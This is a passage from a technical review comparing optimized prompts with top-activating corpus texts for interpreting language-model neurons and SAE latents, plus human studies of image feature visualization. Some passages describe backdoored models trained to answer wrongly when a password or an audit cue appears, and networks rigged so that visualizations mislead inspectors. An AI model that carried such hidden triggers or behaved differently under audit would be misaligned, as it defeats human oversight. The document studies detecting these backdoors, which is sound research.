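Comparisons between the search methods don't resolve the dispute either, because the results depend so much on the set-up. EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents in the tests by Graham and colleagues but on only 37% in those by Cardoso and colleagues. Part of the reason is that Graham and colleagues limited cross-entropy, which left GCG with valid prompts for just 80 of 102 latents. EPO's average activation was still higher without the limit, at 3.3 times the corpus maximum against 2.2 for GCG, so the limit doesn't explain the whole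 gap. Graham and colleagues also used a version of GCG that worked on one prompt at a time, instead of keeping the best of six. When they optimized for the average activation over all tokens rather than the highest, GCG won on 68% of the latents, even within the same range of cross-entropy.

### Tokens with no bearing on the concept

Even a prompt that activates a unit strongly may contain many tokens that contribute nothing. *Demystifying optimized prompts* removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. One optimized prompt, which imitated the effect of a sentence about a boy playing in the grass, contained words such as "Bee", "Squeak", "Bananas" and "dancers" and ended with a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the output by 16.2 on the paper's scale, compared with 2.8 for "Bee", the next most influential token. Across the prompts, one token usually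 had most of the influence, and it was punctuation more often than any other kind of token. The same was true of natural prompts, but readers are more tempted to look for a hidden connection between the words of an optimized one.

The optimized prompts also used tokens that were rare in the training data. The study suggests that the model may have learned too little about these tokens for their embeddings to settle, which could give them unusually large gradients. A rare token may therefore appear in a prompt because of a quirk in its embedding, even if it has nothing to do with the concept.

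This can happen in a simple way if the unit is a direction $v$ in the residual stream. At each position, the residual stream is the sum of the token's own embedding $x$ and everything the layers have added, $u_1, \dots, u_L$. The projection is therefore

$$v \cdot h = v \cdot x + \sum_{l=1}^{L} v \cdot u_l .$$

A search can raise the first term by choosing a token whose embedding points along $v$, whatever the text is about. This may be why an optimized prompt for a Gemma latent that responds to repeated tokens included the fragment "shenan", which occurred only once.

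Overlap between units can cause similar confusion. SAE latents are not perpendicular, and Cardoso and colleagues warn that they can interfere with one another, especially at low activations. Suppose a magnet latent and a compass latent have encoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3. A text with a strength of 20 in the compass direction then adds 6 to the magnet latent's activation before any threshold is applied. If texts about magnets can reach 15, a search that gets stuck at 6 might return a prompt about compasses. This is another reason to distrust prompts whose activations are well below the corpus maximum.

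Fluency penalties also introduce artefacts. The first-generation Gemma 2B assigns surprisingly high probability to fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu" at the start of a text, so a search with a fluency penalty tends to begin its prompts with one of these, whichever unit it targets. Placing the standard opening of a chat message before the prompt makes the first token more sensible, but not more varied.

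The best way to identify irrelevant tokens is to test them. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacement tokens at each position in a finished prompt and recorded how far the activation fell with the best and the worst of them. The exact token matters if even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, and it can be ignored if even the worst makes little difference. For a neuron in layer 2, the important tokens were near the end of the prompt, while a neuron in layer 17 depended much more on earlier words. Because the test changes one token at a time, it can underrate two tokens when either would be enough without the other.

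### One trigger out of many

Most searches optimize only for high activation, so a single run tends to return similar prompts. Thompson and colleagues published a frontier of seven prompts for neuron 2 in layer 12 of Pythia-12B. All seven contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in the fragment "un". They begin differently, with made-up place names such as "HELSTON" or with a phrase about a modest sum. The neuron might respond to negation, to the start of a word such as "unscathed", or to something else that these endings share. It might also have other triggers that this run did not find.

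A test with planted triggers suggests that a search can easily miss one. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma models to answer science questions incorrectly whenever a secret password appeared in the prompt. They used EPO and GCG to search for prompts that made the wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the one-token password, "flower", in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither ever recovered a password of two or three tokens, probably because part of a password doesn't make the wrong answers more likely.

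These searches targeted the model's output, which is a less direct signal than a unit's activation. For a model that gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested an audit, the researchers also trained a classifier to detect the trigger, then optimized prompts for the classifier's direction in activation space. Those prompts caused wrong answers nearly every time. So a search for a single unit's triggers may do much better than 5% if the unit responds gradually as the prompt gets closer to a trigger. An SAE latent that stays at zero until the whole phrase is present would be more like the password.

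The most obvious remedy is to run the search many times. If each run has an independent probability $q$ of reaching a particular trigger, $m$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-q)^m$. With $q = 0.051$, all ten runs in a set of ten miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 58 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. At 200 seconds per run, the time EPO took on Pythia-12B, 58 runs take a little over three hours for one neuron. Thompson and colleagues observe that different random starts tend to get stuck in very different places, so repeating the search produces some variety without changing the method. Their 60 runs on the "for example" neuron found abbreviations, misspellings and the Spanish word "ejemplo".

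More runs help less if most of them find the same trigger. Work on image models addressed this by optimizing several inputs together and rewarding differences between them. Thompson and colleagues suggested doing the same for text but did not try it. ADAPT's separate groups help only partly, because nothing makes them differ from one another.

Another option is to ban tokens. When Thompson and colleagues optimized prompts to make the model predict "dog" as the next word, they rejected any prompt that contained "dog", because otherwise the search often repeated it. The search then produced prompts with "canine" and the French "animaux". An investigator studying a neuron could similarly ban each trigger after finding it and repeat the search until it finds nothing else that activates the neuron strongly. Some triggers could still remain, because the last search might have missed them.

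Different words may also activate a neuron for the same reason. "Example" and "exmaple" could both activate it through one mechanism that detects the word despite the misspelling, while "i.e." activates it through another. Thompson and colleagues would therefore like to search for prompts that activate the same unit through different earlier parts of the model. A diversity term based only on wording could fill a list with misspellings and miss the second mechanism.

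## How do the two methods disagree on the same unit?

The two methods can disagree about how strongly text can activate a unit, or about what kind of text activates it. Most published comparisons measure strength, because this takes only two numbers per unit. Disagreements about the kind of text matter more for explaining the unit, but researchers usually report them as individual cases, so it is hard to say how common they are.

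### Two neurons in Pythia-12B

The most detailed comparison on a single MLP neuron uses the "for example" neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues compared its top 64 texts from 500 million tokens of the Pile with the prompts from 60 runs of EPO. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for such short texts, the best prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the corpus texts did. Less fluent prompts produced even higher activations.

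The top-activating texts and the optimized prompts support the same explanation, but the optimized prompts also contain misspellings, a Spanish word and several phrases stacked together. The table shows the endings of some of these prompts.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
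| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| (* ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

Thompson and colleagues suspect that separate phrases each add to the activation, so a prompt with several of them activates the neuron more. In a forum post about the paper, *Fluent dreaming for language models AI interpretability*, they illustrate this with "example f.ie.", which they say produces a stronger response than "f. example", "f.ex." or "i.e".

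The published prompts are weak evidence for this, because the words before the ending differ too. The stacked "(ie example, if" has a lower activation than the plain "so for example", even though the plain prompt is slightly more fluent. The two strongest prompts, at 10.16 and 10.13, end in the ordinary phrases "example," and "(so for example". The unusual part comes earlier, in words such as "Longlowball in percent apart used number". A test of whether stacking matters would keep the earlier words fixed and change only the ending.

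The misspellings are a more convincing addition. The Pile may well contain "exmaple", but a list of the top 64 texts would omit it if 64 passages with the correct spelling activated the neuron more. Once EPO has produced the misspelling, a researcher can search the corpus for it and record the neuron's activations on it. The prompts do not help explain the neuron's activations below 5.

EPO was less successful on neuron 1000 in layer 3. It again reached higher activations than the corpus search, whose best text had an activation of 4.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.3. But the optimized prompts contained several unrelated triggers, and Thompson and colleagues say these prompts provide only a little evidence about what the neuron does.

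This neuron depends mostly on the last few tokens, so a more systematic test might work better. One could append each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary tokens to the same short text and record the activation. This would take fewer evaluations than a single run of EPO and give the neuron's response to every token instead of a few extreme examples. Repeating the test with other short texts would show how much the preceding words matter.

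### Random directions

EPO's advantage at equal fluency did not extend to random directions in the residual stream of the same model. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 directions at each of seven layers and measured how well the normalized activation vector aligned with each one. They searched for high alignment by scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile, by running EPO, and by sampling 1,024 prompts of random tokens.

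Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so the researchers expressed each alignment $a$ relative to the random prompts for the same direction:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over those 1,024 prompts. A $z$ of 7.5 would be practically impossible to reach by random sampling. If the alignments followed a normal distribution, it would take about 30 trillion prompts on average. (The paper's own estimate is one trillion, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 7.)

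With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest alignments. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus search did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. EPO's prompts became about as fluent as text from the Pile only when the researchers accepted alignments up to three standard deviations below the best.

For random directions, EPO's lead came from text that people would hardly ever write. For the "for example" neuron, EPO led even among fluent prompts, although the corpus search for that neuron covered five times as many tokens. This may be because the neuron responds to a recognizable kind of phrase, which EPO can improve on while keeping the text readable. But EPO was run 60 times for this neuron, and the extra runs could explain some of the difference.

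### A latent about prohibitions or meetings

In 2024, researchers adapted EPO to SAE latents in GPT-2 Small and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For a GPT-2 latent that responds to text about legalization, their first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than any text in the corpus. However, the corpus had only about 3.1 million tokens.

The researchers chose Gemma latents they expected to be interesting and noted a quick impression of each. The optimized prompts mostly matched what they expected from the top-activating texts. For a latent that responds to the word "quite", some of the strongest prompts did little more than repeat the word. A latent for warnings about explicit material seemed to depend only on the few tokens just before where it activated. A higher fluency penalty made the rest of the prompt more readable, but those words had little to do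 with the latent.

One latent produced a real disagreement. The researchers had labelled it "something is prohibited", but its optimized prompts were mostly about meetings. They concluded that their label was probably wrong.

The prompts are not enough to settle this, partly because the search maximized the dot product of the residual stream with the latent's decoder direction, rather than the latent's activation, which is computed with the encoder direction. The two directions are often similar, but text about meetings could align well with the decoder direction without activating the latent much. The researchers warn that their values are not comparable with the activations on Neuronpedia, but they mention only the missing bias and scaling as reasons.

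Four kinds of sentence would help to decide between the labels: a prohibited meeting, a permitted meeting, a prohibited activity such as fishing, and permitted fishing. The latent should activate strongly on both sentences about meetings if it responds to meetings, and on both sentences about prohibitions if it responds to prohibitions. If only the prohibited meeting activates it, it responds to the combination, and each label describes half of it. If everything except permitted fishing activates it, the latent may be polysemantic, and each method may have found a different trigger. The test would need several examples of each kind, because any one sentence could activate the latent for some other reason.

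### How often prompts beat the corpus

Graham and colleagues report how often optimized prompts activate SAE latents more strongly than the top-activating texts do. Their benchmark, ContextBench, contains 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the detailed results cover only the 102 from Gemma. They selected the latents by hand for variety and interest, and left out any that were active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, so the results may not hold for randomly chosen latents.

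They ran EPO three times per latent, starting from random pieces of web text, and compared the results with top-activating texts from Neuronpedia. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. For comparison, they also gave GPT-4o the top-activating texts and Neuronpedia's explanation, and asked it to write sentences that would activate the latent strongly.

| Method | Beat the top-activating texts, highest activation | 95% interval | Beat them, average activation |
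|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 92–99% | 67% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 90–99% | 58% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 93–100% | 50% |
| GCG | 69% | 58–79% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 9–26% | 26% |

The problem with the benchmark's divisor does not affect these percentages much, since dividing two activations by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. The limits on cross-entropy matter more because they removed 208 of the 1,011 top-activating texts, which for some latents may have included the text with the highest activation. In those cases EPO's prompt only had to exceed a lower activation, so 95% probably slightly overestimates how often EPO exceeded the corpus maximum.

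The figure for GCG also leaves out latents for which it produced no prompt within the limits. If these count as failures, GCG beat the corpus on a little over half of the 102 latents.

The last column uses the average activation over a text's tokens as both the search target and the score. EPO's lead shrinks considerably, and EPO-Inpainting only matches Neuronpedia's texts. This is surprising, because Neuronpedia selects its texts for their highest activation, so they should be easier to beat on the average. The result depends heavily on how the activations in a text are combined into one number.

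GPT-4o's low score suggests that the top-activating texts and the explanation often left out something that makes the activation high. The explanation might have been broadly right but missed a particular word or construction, or it might have been wrong.

Graham and colleagues illustrate both possibilities. For one latent, the top-activating texts are mostly about recent celebrities, while EPO and its variants produced prompts that mention famous people from the past and activate the latent more strongly. "Famous people" therefore seems a better explanation than "recent celebrities". But web text also mentions plenty of historical figures, so it is odd that so few appear in the top-activating texts. Either the corpus was too small, or something else in the optimized prompts raised the activation. Swapping the names between the celebrity texts and the optimized prompts would separate the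 effect of the names from the effect of the surrounding wording.

For another latent, Neuronpedia's explanation was misleading. The latent responds mostly to the number "1", and EPO produced prompts that activated it strongly, while GPT-4o followed the explanation and did poorly. The prompts disagree with the written explanation here, but not necessarily with the top-activating texts. Those texts may have contained the number, and the model that wrote the explanation may have overlooked it. A researcher who finds such a conflict should reread the texts before attributing the conflict to the corpus.

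*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* reported a case similar to the celebrity latent in 2018, in a small image-caption model. For the output unit that predicts the word "race", the five-word sequence from the corpus that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimized input mentioned both horses and motorbikes and reached 13.32. The comparison used only the top corpus text, so a longer list might have included motorbikes.

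In the same model, optimized inputs also left out words that did not seem to matter. For one unit that predicts features of the picture, the best corpus text was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", and the optimized input was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas". Optimized inputs for such units rarely contained function words like "a" and "and", but those for units that predict the next word sometimes did, as in "under an" before "umbrella". The paper concludes that the picture-predicting part of the model ignores function words, while the word-predicting part has learned some grammar. This would be hard to see from corpus texts alone, because captions nearly always contain function words.

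### Higher activations and worse explanations

A win rate compares $f(t^*)$, the activation of the optimized prompt, with the corpus maximum $M_D$. It does not use the predictions $g(t)$ that someone would make from an explanation, so it cannot measure whether the explanation is faithful.

The optimized prompt "kettle kettle boil steaming" activates the invented kettle neuron at 9.6, compared with 7.1 for the top corpus text. But it would lead to much the same explanation as the corpus texts, and neither mentions the leases that account for most of the neuron's activity. A smaller corpus would also make optimized prompts beat the corpus more often, even with the same prompts. An optimized prompt that activates a latent less than the corpus texts do can still be informative, for example by showing that the latent does not depend on the language of those texts.

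*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations as well as activations. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write texts that activate a given direction in the original model. They rewarded the copy based on the cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations on each text. The trained copy can write texts for new directions without a separate search for each.

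The generated texts are fluent, and on most measures they align with their targets much better than corpus texts do. When the target was an activation vector from a held-out passage, a single generated text reached a cosine similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best text from a 10-million-token corpus reached 0.60. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025, so reaching 0.80 would take about 2.5 billion tokens if that trend continued.

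For held-out SAE latents, a set of eight generated texts activated the latent 89% of the time and exceeded its highest corpus activation for 30% of latents. But the explanations a language model wrote from these texts described the latents less well than explanations based on corpus passages. Compared with a win rate, this is much better evidence that reaching high activations is different from explaining a latent.

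The 30% may look low beside EPO's 95% on ContextBench, but the model, the corpus and the target of the optimization all differ. De Schamphelaere and colleagues maximized cosine similarity, while a latent's activation also depends on the length of the activation vector $h$:

$$w \cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos(w,h),$$

where $w$ is the latent's encoder direction. A text can therefore align better with the latent and still activate it less. If $w$ has length 1, a cosine of 0.5 with a vector of length 100 gives 50, while a cosine of 0.6 with a vector of length 70 gives only 42.

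The generated texts were also less varied than the corpus texts, which may be why they led to worse explanations. An explainer that receives eight similar texts can describe what they share, but it has little evidence about what else activates the latent.

Generated texts were more useful than texts from a corpus search for recognizing a known concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built 334 steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a concept when added to its activations. Each vector was the difference between the model's average activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it. A language model then read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly for 95.8% of the vectors when the texts were generated and 61.4% when they came from a corpus search.

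This is consistent with the result for SAE latents. A reader needs only one clear example to choose among ten concepts, and a single generated text was enough 93.7% of the time. A reader who has to explain a latent well must also know how far its response extends, so variety in the examples matters more. The kind of unit may matter too. An SAE learns its latents from activations on real text, so a corpus is likely to contain good examples of them, whereas a difference between two averages need not be close to the activation vector of any real text.

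The same researchers also planted triggers in the model, so that the correct answers were known. They trained small additions to its weights that changed the output whenever a particular word or three-digit code appeared, then examined the direction each addition used to detect its trigger. Optimized texts revealed 69% of the word triggers and none of the codes, compared with 49% and 5% for corpus texts. Both methods were scored using whichever sign of the direction gave the better result, and the corpus search for words covered only half of the additions. Even with these limitations, the optimized texts were clearly not better for every kind of trigger.

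### Interpreting a disagreement

When the optimized prompt activates the neuron less than the top-activating texts do, the usual explanation is that the search stopped too early, but the corpus maximum may also be an outlier. Cardoso and colleagues therefore report both the ratio of each prompt's activation to the corpus maximum and the rank the prompt would have among the top 15 distinct texts. Suppose one text has an activation of 20 and the other 14 are between 8 and 10. A prompt with an activation of 12 has a ratio of only 0.6 but would rank second. It activates the neuron more than all but one of the top texts, and that text is worth examining more closely.

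Texts can also look unrelated because some latents have more to do with the word the model is about to produce than with the words it has read. "The giraffe looks to its" and "by the end there was nobody" have no topic in common, but the next word could be "left" in both. For this reason, Cardoso and colleagues gave their raters the three most likely next tokens after each prompt. Anyone who compares optimized prompts with corpus passages should do the same for the passages, cutting each one off at the token with the highest activation.

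Each kind of disagreement in the table describes how the optimized prompts differ from the top-activating texts. A unit can show more than one kind. The optimized prompts for the "for example" neuron, for instance, activate it more strongly and are more varied than the top-activating texts.

| Optimized prompts | Example | Likely cause | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern, but stronger | "For example" after a string of odd words | The search combines helpful words that people do not write together | Replacing the odd words with ordinary ones lowers the activation to about the corpus level, but removing the phrase eliminates most of it |
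| Broader | Past as well as recent celebrities | The corpus has few texts with the extra trigger, or they rank too low for the list | The extra trigger still activates the unit strongly in ordinary sentences |
| Narrower | Generated texts for Qwen latents, which vary less than corpus texts | The search found one trigger and produced variations on it | Short corpus texts with other triggers also activate the unit strongly, and searches that start from them keep those triggers |
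| Unrelated | Meetings instead of prohibitions | The unit has several triggers, the texts share a likely next word, or the search maximized a different quantity | With the same measure of activation, each topic activates the unit without the other; the likely next words match; or the prompts barely activate the unit itself |
| Weaker | The few ContextBench latents on which EPO lost to the corpus | The search stopped too early, or the unit needs more preceding text than the prompt can hold | A top-activating text cut to the prompt's length keeps its high activation if the search failed, and loses it if the unit needs the earlier text |

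## What did experiments on image models find about the two methods?

Researchers have compared the two methods on image models in controlled experiments with people, mostly between 2020 and 2023. Participants saw either the photographs that activate a unit most or images that an optimizer had produced for it, and then predicted how the unit would respond to new photographs. This measures what people learn from the examples, which comparing activations cannot do. The experiments also test the original argument for optimization, that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them, on the kind of model it was first made about.

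The unit in most of these experiments is a channel of a convolutional network. A channel responds to the same pattern at every position in the image, and the researchers usually averaged its activation over all positions.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used GoogLeNet, the network from the original work on feature visualization. In the standard version of the task, the participant saw nine reference images with very high activations for a channel and nine with very low ones. The references were either all photographs or all synthetic. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to choose the one that activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be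 right half the time.

Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of reference images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One high | 64% | 73% |

The margins of error are between two and five points. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. People who already knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. Using channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations made no significant difference either.

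The size of the gap is uncertain, but photographs did better in every version of the experiment. They may have had an unfair advantage, because the test photographs came from the same dataset and the same extremes of activation. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. This is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't address the argument about causes. Suppose a channel responds to stitching and its top photographs show baseballs. The test photograph with the high activation will probably show a baseball too, so a participant who wrongly thinks the channel detects baseballs will still choose correctly. The task therefore can't expose the kind of mistake that optimization is supposed to prevent.

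### Covering part of the photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test of causal understanding in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it left the channel's activation lowest and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to stitching should notice which square hides the stitching and choose the other copy.

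The test covered 18 channels and had five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. It was 60% with no reference images, and only this condition differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

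Optimized images therefore showed no advantage on the kind of question they were meant to answer, but photographs no longer had an advantage either. This would be expected if part of the photographs' earlier advantage came from objects that appear alongside the feature, although the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference. People scored only about seven points higher with reference images than without them, and always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered scores 63%. With margins of error of three to five points on each score, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of about five points for either method.

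A large square that covers a baseball's stitching also covers much of the ball, so this test would not settle whether a channel responds to stitching or to baseballs. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit its precision.

### Larger networks and newer visualizations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. They recruited more than 1,900 people and chose about 84 units at random from each network. Participants who saw photographs were right about 80% of the time. Synthetic images were less helpful in every network tested with them. The researchers made none for the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. Synthetic images were more useful for a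 network trained to resist adversarial inputs than for its ordinary version, but photographs were still far better.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two networks by taking the strongly activating test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and close to chance with synthetic images, so examples from the extreme gave people a poor idea of which photographs activate a unit slightly less strongly. The researchers consider this a fair test because each unit's activations form a single smooth peak, so the new test photographs should resemble the old ones. But two kinds of input with overlapping activations can also form a single peak.

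Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the most activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could do this by ruling out the test photograph that looked more like the low-activation references, so the scores don't only measure how useful the most activating photographs are.

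This shortcut may favour photographs over synthetic images, because low-activation photographs should be easier to match with a test photograph. Three of Borowski's participants said that the low-activation images were important to their decisions. But participants also did better with photographs when they saw a single high-activation image and no low-activation ones (73% against 64%), so the shortcut cannot explain the whole gap.

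All these comparisons used the 2017 visualization method, sometimes with new settings, but newer methods exist. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image and optimizes only the phases, which determine how the frequencies line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it produces in earlier layers have the same distribution as those from real images that activate the unit. It does not maximize the unit's activation.

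In a study with 58 people, participants described what VITAL's images represented more accurately than they did for other synthetic images. The main tasks compared synthetic methods with one another, so they do not show whether VITAL's images are more useful than photographs. For units inside the network, participants rated how well each synthetic image matched the top-activating image crops. As with the human ratings of ADAPT's prompts, an image can score well by matching the top-activating examples even when those examples are misleading. VITAL also uses such crops to build its images, which should make a good match easier.

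Researchers still disagree about optimization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) repeats the original argument for it and adds that a dataset may not contain everything a neuron responds to. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites the occlusion experiment as evidence that synthetic images explain little more than photographs do.

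### Networks with false visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether an optimized image needs to have anything to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They built networks in which it does not. In one example, $F$ is the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of a unit that responds to donuts. The researchers added a classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Their new unit $A$ can be written as

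$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x),$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit thus responds to feathers in photographs, but an optimizer that maximizes $A$ produces a donut. The classifier's task is easy because the optimizer starts from random noise, and its images look unlike photographs at every stage.

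The researchers added such a circuit to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer and could then rearrange the visualizations as they liked. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Another version needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added a component that stays at zero over the range of activations that photographs produce and dominates the unit's output above that range. This gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

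Both manipulations require access to the network, and Geirhos and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. Top-activating photographs would expose the false donut unit by showing feathers. But Geirhos and colleagues cite later work in which an adversary manipulated the top photographs too, so using both methods is not a complete defence. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) also studies this threat.

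To look for a similar gap in an unaltered network, the researchers used GoogLeNet's output units, each of which stands for a known class. They compared the activations that different images produced in every layer, using rank correlation, and put the results on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ that between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ that between a class's photographs and its synthetic images. A score of 1 means that the network processes a synthetic cat as similarly to photographs of cats as it does another photograph of a cat. A score of 0 means that the similarity is only as high as for a photograph of something else, such as a pizza. The score was close to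 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but their measurement does not support so strong a conclusion. The correlation counts every unit in a layer, including many that may have little effect on the cat unit. A synthetic cat with no sofa or lawn behind it would leave some of those units inactive, even if it activated the cat unit through the same detectors for ears and fur. Comparing only the units that contribute to the cat unit would be a more direct test. For language models, an experiment in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* came closer to such a test by disabling selected coordinates, which in most layers affected optimized and natural prompts about equally.

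### What a maximum can guarantee

The same researchers also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a maximum. Suppose a person knows which inputs give a function $f$ its highest and lowest values, and knows both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Predicting the midpoint for every other input guarantees an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Without knowing more about $f$, no rule can guarantee a smaller error than predicting the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum. This holds even if the person knows that $f$ comes from a neural network, because for any such function there is another with the same extremes that behaves differently in between. If the invented kettle neuron has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 9.6, the best guaranteed prediction for "he signed the lease" is 4.8, which could be wrong by 4.8 in either direction. The person also can't be certain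 whether the value of $f$ on a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. That becomes possible if $f$ is known to change slowly enough from one input to another.

These are worst-case results, and real units must be more regular, since participants who saw synthetic images did much better than chance on the easy task. The reasoning also applies to top-activating texts, because a list of 64 inputs does not limit what an arbitrary function does on other inputs. The results are therefore a reason to test explanations from either method on new inputs, but they do not favor a corpus search.

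### From pixels to tokens

The theoretical limits also apply to text because they do not depend on anything specific to images, but the accuracy figures probably do not carry over. An image optimizer usually reaches activations well above any that a photograph produces, so synthetic images did worse than photographs even though the search had succeeded. A text search often stops below the corpus maximum, so optimized prompts can mislead for an additional reason. However, an image optimizer can exploit faint pixel patterns that people cannot see, whereas people can read every token in a prompt.

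Fluency is also easier to measure than the realism of an image. Some of Borowski's participants found the synthetic images exhausting, so it is hard to tell whether these images contained less information or were harder to take in. With text, a researcher could choose optimized prompts and corpus passages with similar cross-entropy and test whether one kind still helped participants more. It should also be harder to manipulate fluent prompts with a circuit like the one above, because its classifier would have to distinguish them from ordinary text.

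Readable prompts also allow more precise experiments. An investigator can replace one word and run the model again, which is much more selective than covering a large square of a photograph. But people may feel they understand a prompt when they don't. In the main study by Colin and colleagues, which showed photographs and synthetic images together, participants were most confident about the SAE latents of the vision model DINOv2. Yet DINOv2 ranked last of the six models both in how well participants could locate what activated a latent and in how much their descriptions agreed.

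Two human studies of SAE latents in language models each cover part of what Borowski's experiment did. ADAPT's raters saw optimized prompts but did not predict any activations. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people were asked to identify a non-activating text, but their examples all came from a corpus. In a full counterpart, one group would see top-activating passages and another would see optimized prompts, and both would then predict which of two new passages activates the unit more. Some of those pairs should differ by a single word, so that readers who mistook something that often appears with the cause for the cause itself would get them wrong.

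## How can an explanation be scored against the neuron?

In the image experiments, people had to predict how a unit would respond to photographs they hadn't seen. Researchers who study language models usually have another language model make the predictions, because it can check thousands of explanations cheaply. They then compare the scoring model's predictions from an explanation with the unit's real activations. The tests differ in what the model has to predict and in which texts they use. Because of these differences, the same explanation can get a nearly perfect score on one test and do no better than guessing on another.

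### Predicting every activation

Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons by simulation. The scoring model reads the explanation and a text, and predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_i$ and the real ones $a_i$,

$$s = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

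where the bars mark averages. It rewards predictions that rise and fall in the right places and ignores their overall size. If the real activations are 2, 4 and 10, predictions of 1, 2 and 5 get a perfect score. OpenAI's scoring code, in *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, also calculates one minus the average error divided by the average size of the real activations. That measure gives only 0.5 here, but the code treats the correlation as the preferred score. This seems reasonable, since a phrase like "boiling liquids" implies where to expect activation but not how much.

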